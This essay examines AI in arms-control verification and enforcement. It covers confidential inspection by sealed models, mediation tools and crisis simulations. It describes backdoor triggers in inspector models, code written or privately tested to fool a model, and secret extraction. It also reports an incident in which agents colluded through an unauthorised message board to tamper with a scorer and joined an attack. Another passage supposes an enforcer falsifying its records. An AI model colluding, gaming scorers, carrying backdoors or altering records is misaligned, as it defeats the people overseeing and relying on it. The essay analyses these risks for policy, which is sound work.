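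The IAEA wants people to validate AI outputs and keep checking their quality as long as a system is in use. It also says AI cannot replace its inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A model can therefore flag a tunnel entrance for an analyst to look at, but the analyst has to decide what the picture shows.

The same tools could help a future AI inspectorate. Baker and colleagues suggest putting cameras in AI data centres to check that nobody removes chips or tampers with them. Software could review that footage much as it does in nuclear plants.

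### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI inspectorate uses software to review 10,000 sites a year, 10 of which are breaking the rules. The software catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites. It will find about 9.5 of the violations and raise about 200 false alarms (2% of 9,990). Fewer than one in 20 alarms will be real, even though the software classifies about 98% of sites correctly.

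Early-warning systems have the same problem with rare nuclear attacks. But an inspectorate usually has more time than a president, so it can check again. The table assumes each further check has the same error rates and is independent of the others.

| Stage | Violations still flagged | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| After a second check | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |
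| After a third check | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

Each check also screens out a few real violations. The checks may not be independent, because an analyst who looks at the same blurred satellite image as the software could easily make the same mistake. A site visit would be a better second check than another look at the image.

Visiting every flagged site would be manageable. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, and about 210 extra visits would add only 7% to a workload of that size. But governments might treat an alarm as a confirmed finding before anyone has visited the site.

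An honest country with 50 reviewed sites has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if errors at different sites are independent. If its rival responded to any alarm by racing, inspectors in the simple arms-race game would need to catch about 76% of cheating to deter it, up from a third.

Publishing unverified alarms would also help governments acting in bad faith. A government that wanted to leave an agreement could use a false alarm as its excuse, and one that was cheating could point to the 200 false alarms and claim that the alarm about its own activity was false too. The inspectorate should therefore keep alarms confidential, ask the state for an explanation and accuse it only on evidence that other governments can examine.

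### A model as a confidential inspector

Some evidence is too secret for human inspectors to see. Suppose a treaty bans drones that can attack people without an operator's approval. Inspectors would have to read the drones' software, which no army would willingly show to a rival.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round such problems. The two sides would agree in advance on a model, the exact question, the form of the input and the permitted answers. For the drone, the question might be whether the program can attack a person whom no operator has approved as a target. The army would load its code into a sealed computer, the model would read it, and a filter would let out only "yes" or "no". The computer would then erase its memory.

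Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted, while the company wants to protect its business secrets. This is their closest example to weapons inspection, which they do not discuss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI treaties. It suggests that a model both sides trust could verify complex claims without revealing the underlying data, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

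Warhead inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. Radiation measurements can show that a warhead is genuine, but they can also reveal its design. To protect the design, inspectors use information barriers, which are electronics or software that show them only "pass" or "fail". One common method compares the warhead with a template, another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the comparison is useless if the template is a fake. Inspectors also have to trust the information barrier, which its owner could have rigged to pass anything.

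Researchers have tried to reduce the need for that trust by removing the software. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a method from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The owner prepares films that already carry the negative of the template's X-ray-like image, and inspectors choose at random which film goes behind which object. Radiation passing through a matching object adds the positive image, so the film turns an even grey and reveals nothing about the design. An owner who prepared one film to suit a fake would have an even chance of being caught in each round, and a chance of less than one in 1,000 of passing ten rounds. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a different system that makes the whole measurement without programmable parts.

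Cryptographic methods can protect computations in a similar way. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why, and multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without seeing each other's data. Both rely on mathematics instead of trust that an AI model will work as intended. But they need a precisely defined calculation, and it is hard to define one that determines whether a program could attack a person without approval.

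Running a language model under encryption would avoid that difficulty but is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to process each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a model that used 1,000 tokens to work through a problem would take about three and a half days. A model in a sealed hardware environment runs at nearly normal speed.

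| Method | What it can establish | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Whether a warhead matches a template or has agreed properties | The electronics, and the template if there is one |
| Physical zero-knowledge test | Whether two objects match | The template and the test equipment |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a precisely defined calculation gives the claimed result | The mathematics, and that the input is genuine |
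| Model in a sealed computer | The answer to an open question about code or documents | The model, the hardware and the input |

The sealed model can handle the broadest questions, but it also requires the most trust. Researchers working on warhead verification are removing programmable parts from their equipment because someone could hide a way to cheat in them. A language model is harder to check, since it has billions of weights that no inspector can read through.

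### Who trained the model?

A state that trained the model could build a back door into it. For example, the model might answer "no" whenever the code contained a particular harmless-looking comment. Normal tests would probably miss this, because nobody else would know which comment to try. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for back doors, which is a large assumption when the states involved are rivals.

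China's attempt to use AI to identify warheads shows how secrecy makes such systems harder to check. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, trained on simulated data, that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge procedure so that inspectors would not need a template. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the team could not publish specific data because warhead designs are classified. An American inspector would therefore struggle to check what the system had learned to identify as a warhead. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reports that gaining military approval and persuading countries such as the United States to accept the system were further obstacles.

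Each side could instead supply its own model to read the same code. A back door in one model would then show up as a disagreement between the two. People would still have to find out which model was wrong, and two models can share a weakness that neither side planted.

An AI inspector would need to be competent as well as honest. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. This is weak evidence about today's models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even then. The model also wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. An AI inspector might therefore do better by writing a test program that both sides could examine.

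### Can a state fool it?

A state could cheat most easily by submitting the wrong code. A hash can prove which file the model analyzed, but not that the army's drones run the same file. Inspectors would need to compare that file with the software on randomly chosen drones, and to do that they would again have to trust the drone's own computer.

A state could also write its code to mislead the model, for instance by scattering a forbidden function across many harmless-looking files. If it had its own copy of the model, it could privately test different versions of the code until one passed. Even if each version had only a 1% chance of passing, 300 independent attempts would give the state a 95% chance of finding at least one that passed.

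Both sides need to examine the model closely to rule out back doors, but a state that can examine it can also practise deceiving it. They could approve several models and pick one at random on the day of the inspection, so a cheat would have to be able to fool all of them. This would help less if the same trick worked on most models. Duddu and He's attacks do not settle whether it would, because they were designed to extract secrets, not to make a model miss a violation.

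### Can it leak?

Duddu and He ran three small open models inside protected hardware and asked them questions about texts containing names, places and other details the models were supposed to withhold. Without extra defences, hostile questions extracted protected details in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. Training the models to resist and adding a second model to check and rewrite their answers cut the leak rate to 4% or less. The true rate may be higher, because an automatic tool chose which details to protect, and the tests could not count leaks of anything it missed.

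A rate of 4% would be too high for weapons secrets if inspectors could ask hundreds of questions and receive answers in sentences. Allowing only "yes" or "no" limits each answer to one bit of information, but an inspector could still locate a hidden site anywhere on Earth to within a square metre with 49 well-chosen questions. The two sides would have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

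Information can also escape through the computer's timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. Duddu and He fix the number of tokens in every answer so its length reveals nothing, but they do not study attacks on the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a stricter design, in which engineers X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprint and run it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The inspected state could also keep the machine afterwards, so inspectors could not take home any secrets stored on it.

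### Is the agreed model the one running?

Duddu and He's system uses attestation. The processor computes a hash of the model's weights, then signs the hash and a random number that the inspector has just chosen, using a key protected by the hardware. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signature. Hashing the model took only about a minute. But both sides must trust the hardware's manufacturers, in this case the American companies Intel and Nvidia, and China is unlikely to do so.

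Other methods rely less on the manufacturer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact trace of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's tests, this trace revealed every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that the checker has to repeat the calculation using the model's weights. Two governments that had agreed on a model could both hold the weights, but the inspector would also need the secret code used as input. The method would therefore work only on test files that both sides could see.

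*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to identify a model from its pattern of one-token answers to simple questions. The operator could defeat this check by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Inspectors could make this harder by planting realistic test programs that contain known violations among the army's real programs. A machine rigged to approve everything would fail this test, but the test would not detect a back door that responded only to the army's secret marker.

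If an AI inspector reports a violation without showing its evidence, it may be mistaken, but the accused government would have nothing specific to rebut and could not prove its innocence without revealing the code it wanted to protect. Its rival would have only the model's answer to go on. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to follow up such a report, for example by letting a few experts from a neutral country read the relevant part of the program.

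## Could AI systems be given authority to mediate, judge or enforce?

AI systems could already help negotiators draft compromises, and experiments give this use some support. Nothing so far justifies letting an AI system punish a state. The case for AI judges and enforcers rests on theory about systems that nobody has built, and the way AI agents behaved in 2026 is a reason not to trust current models with such powers.

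The table separates four roles by what the AI may do before a human approves anything.

| Role | What the AI does without approval | What the case rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Proposes wording | Experiments with the British public |
| Adviser | Recommends a response to a council | Simulated crises, with worrying results |
| Judge | Rules on whether a state has broken an agreement | A theoretical sketch |
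| Enforcer | Applies a penalty | Theoretical sketches |

Negotiators can throw away a bad draft. A state whose data centre an AI system has just shut down has already suffered the penalty.

### Drafting a compromise

The best experimental evidence comes from the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 5,700 people in Britain.

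Members of a small group each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best statements. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

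In 75 groups of six, the researchers trained one member as the mediator and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not when people only exchanged opinions.

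A 56% preference is a modest advantage over amateur mediators, who also had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. In other groups, members preferred the AI's revised statement to its first draft about two thirds of the time, so revision seems to be an important part of the method.

The method would be harder to use with diplomats than with these volunteers, who gave their own opinions and lost nothing by agreeing. A delegate follows a government's instructions and may exaggerate an objection to move the draft toward that government's position. Tessler and colleagues say the method needs participants who act in good faith.

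A system that looks for text everyone will endorse may also produce weak text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's related criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. If the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had used such a system in September 2026, it might well have proposed dropping the predictability requirement, as the diplomats did. A chair could instead ask for several packages, such as one that keeps the requirement but applies it to fewer weapons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that designers can also use these systems for other tasks, including restating each side's view so that the others understand it.

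Researchers have also built tools for real conflicts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, made one called Strategic Headwinds to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine. According to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, CSIS staff trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to look for areas of agreement. But news articles mostly record what governments demand in public, while a mediator needs to know what terms they would accept. Those terms also change during a war because the two sides keep reassessing their strength, as CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* explains.

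Other projects are closer to a mediator's daily work. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that in Yemen, AI models built for the local language picked up subtleties that generic tools missed. Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus designed an automated mediator that prepares the parties before they negotiate. AI Today's *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports that it matched human mediators on key measures in early evaluations. Conciliation Resources' *AI and future mediation* expects AI to assist mediators, not replace them, which seems right while the parties still have to trust someone with knowledge of how much they would really concede.

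### Advising a council

A council overseeing an arms agreement might ask an AI system how to respond to a suspected violation. IFIT, a conflict-resolution institute in Spain, reported in July 2025 that all the major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts. Two studies from 2026 describe in more detail how models behave in a crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents built into the simulation caused it twice more.

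No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Arms agreements would often create deadlines too, because a council would have to act before a rival finished a forbidden training run.

These results probably exaggerate the danger from an AI adviser. The models played leaders in a contest that always produced a winner, whereas a council would ask for advice on preserving an agreement. The sample was also small, at 21 games.

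*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead, and many more of them. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers.

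Some of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. His rates are still far higher than 28%, so the competitive setting probably mattered too.

The advice often changed between runs, which is the more serious finding for a council. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could therefore keep asking until it got the advice it wanted and show the council only that answer.

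The models' advice also varied by country. In otherwise identical crises, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different doctrines, and some answers did refer to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But advice on whether a state has broken a treaty should not depend on which state it is. A council could test for such differences by swapping the countries' names, running each version many times and publishing all the answers.

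It would also have to word its questions carefully. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control about 70% of the time, but the prompts allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The high refusal rates may therefore be partly due to the limited options rather than hostility to arms control.

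### Ruling on compliance

An AI judge would decide whether a state had broken an agreement, and no council vote could change the ruling. The appeal is clear from the case of Iran, whose partners Russia and China voted against reporting it to the Security Council. An AI judge would not favor any state unless its makers built in a preference.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) sketches how an institution could use AI to judge disputes. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The institution would store one or more AI judges and start a fresh copy for each dispute, so that earlier cases could not gradually change the judge's values. For an important ruling, it would start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order and treat disagreement as a warning. This is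 a theoretical argument about feasibility, which the paper does not test.

Suppose two countries sign a treaty banning training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains two models with 6 × 10²⁵ each and merges them. The wording may allow this, since neither run exceeds the limit, but it seems to defeat the treaty's purpose. The negotiators may have left the point vague because they could not agree on it. An AI judge that settled it would be making new law for both countries. Human judges sometimes make law too, but states help choose them and can read their reasons. An AI judge's real reasons would be harder to establish. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told WBHM that it is "really difficult to know why" a model calculates what it does.

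Using many copies of an AI judge would reduce random errors. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

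### An enforcer that neither side controls

The strongest case for giving AI real power is that it could let rivals make promises they cannot now make. Two governments may both prefer restraint to an arms race, but neither can guarantee what it will do in five years, when breaking the agreement might pay. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a way out, which they describe as speculative:

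1. The rivals find a compromise that both prefer to a race.
2. They jointly design an AI system whose goal is to uphold it.
3. Both inspect the system before they switch it on.
4. They give it enough power, including military power if necessary, that neither could gain by breaking the compromise later.

Neither side would then need to trust the other, because the enforcer would stop either from cheating.

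An enforcer this strong would come close to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could prevent dangerous arms races. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, without governing daily life.

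It is hard to decide how strong an AI enforcer should be. If the United States or China could overpower the enforcer, each would still have to worry that the other would do so, and the commitment problem would remain. If neither could, nobody could correct the enforcer if it went wrong. Bostrom makes a similar point about singletons in general. When one state goes bad, others can compete with it, intervene or take in its refugees, but a singleton has no neighbours that could do these things.

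### Could rivals build one they trusted?

The rivals would first have to specify what they wanted and confirm that the system had adopted it. Finnveden and colleagues thought this was easier than the general problem of making AI pursue its designers' goals. An enforcer would need only human-level ability, its makers could spend years studying it, and it would not have to decide every borderline case exactly as they would. But they acknowledged that nobody had solved even the easier problem. The United States and China have not yet defined "major military operation" in their understanding on human involvement, so they have no agreed text for a machine to uphold.

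The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason for caution. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability at the time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what was found by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. METR also documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

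This weakens one safeguard that Finnveden and colleagues propose, having some AI systems supervise others. Supervision is of little use if the supervisors help the other systems evade the rules. If an AI enforcer's makers rate it by how many violations remain unresolved, it might also alter the records instead of stopping the cheating.

The incident is good evidence against giving current agents power over states, but much weaker evidence about what governments could build with decades of work. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and nobody had selected them for loyalty to an agreement. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and what it did to avoid detection. Governments could test any candidate enforcer on both measures.

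The rivals would also have to protect a finished enforcer from tampering. They could store copies in several countries and require both governments to approve every change. But each copy would be on some state's territory, and that state could cut its power or seize it. To prevent this, the enforcer would need armed guards or weapons of its own, which would bring it closer to a singleton.

States would also have their own AI systems. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI agents with incentives to break the law make it harder for countries to commit in advance, for instance to stop racing and share the economic gains. A president who orders officials to break a treaty may face refusals and leaks, whereas obedient software might carry out the order. Better ways to make binding commitments could make both promises and threats more credible. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI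 scenarios* that the ability to bind oneself fundamentally changes bargaining, and a state could use it to build a machine that retaliates automatically.

A state will obey a ruling it dislikes only if the enforcer controls something the state needs. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* sketches an international body that would restrict access to the compute and models under its control. Member states would hold collective off-switches and could intervene on their own in extreme cases. This division of power makes it harder for the body to become tyrannical, but governments would again have to decide whether to act. An off-switch also works only on hardware that has one, so it would not ground drones that an army already owned.

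Automatic penalties should start with reversible measures, because an enforcer may make mistakes. If it wrongly stopped a shipment of chips, it could release them a week later, but if it shut down a data centre processing early-warning signals during a crisis, the damage might be permanent. However, reversible measures also put the least pressure on a determined government.

### Who would answer for it?

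Suppose an AI enforcer wrongly blocked a country's chip imports for six months, and several companies went bankrupt. International law can hold states and international organisations responsible, but not software. The companies would struggle to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts and only states can bring cases against each other in the International Court of Justice. A treaty would need to name a body to hear appeals and pay compensation. Compensation could work for financial losses, but if an armed AI enforcer killed people unlawfully, it might be impossible to find a person who had made the decision.

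Another danger is that an AI enforcer's goals could become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Safeguards that stop a rival from changing the enforcer's goals would also stop later generations from correcting them. For example, a limit of 10²⁶ operations that seems strict today could be useless in ten years, or could block medical research that nobody had foreseen.

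One proposal is to make the institution resist every change except those from approved sources, such as a democratic vote. An expiry date on the enforcer's powers would also help, since governments would have to renew them instead of fighting to remove them. But a rival could try to take control of any process for making legitimate changes, so the states would still need to trust whoever counted the votes.

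Whoever built an AI enforcer would have more influence than anyone else. Most of the companies capable of building one are American or Chinese, and their engineers would know its weaknesses best. They would keep their influence after the first inspection, because the system would need updates to counter new methods of attack. If the United States and China built it together, the country in the lead would have to share methods it wants to keep secret. Other countries would be subject to a system they had not designed and could not fully examine.

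### One violation, two responses

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on the 10²⁶ limit, and an air force laboratory in one of them starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 96,000 registered chips. The run will take 90 days and cross the limit on day 30.

| | Security Council | Automatic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides after day 30? | Fifteen governments | Nobody, because the states fixed the penalty in advance |
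| Can the violator block it? | Yes, with its veto | Not lawfully |
| Likely result | A debate, while the run finishes on day 90 | The violator's chip deliveries stop on day 30 |
| What if the alarm is false? | The accused state can explain before any penalty | An honest state suffers first and explains later |

The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. The automatic system is therefore better at punishing a permanent member that has actually cheated.

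The weakness of automatic penalties is false alarms. In the simple arms-race game, mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each state and a race is worth 1. Suppose a false alarm leads to a race and also brings an automatic penalty of *s* points. If the chance of a false alarm is *q*, an honest state gets 3 − *q*(2 + *s*) points on average. When *q* is 10%, an honest state gets 2.7 points if the penalty is 1, but only 1 point if the penalty is 18, which is no better than an open race. Designers therefore cannot keep raising the penalty until it deters all cheating, because honest states would refuse to join.

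A delayed penalty would avoid the worst of both systems. After an alarm, the accused state would have ten days to explain itself, and inspectors could visit during that time. The penalty would then take effect unless three quarters of a council voted to stop it. Sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a similar rule, which required a vote to stop them rather than to impose them. The chemical weapons treaty also requires a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection. In the example, the penalty would begin on day 40, when the laboratory had completed less than half of its run.

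The delay would give officials time to catch a false alarm, and the accused state could not veto the penalty. The penalty would still have to hurt, and stopping deliveries would not switch off the 96,000 chips the laboratory already had. The United States and China would also have to give up the protection that their vetoes give them in the Security Council. But if they were willing to do that, they could write the delay and the voting rule into an ordinary treaty, without an AI judge or enforcer.
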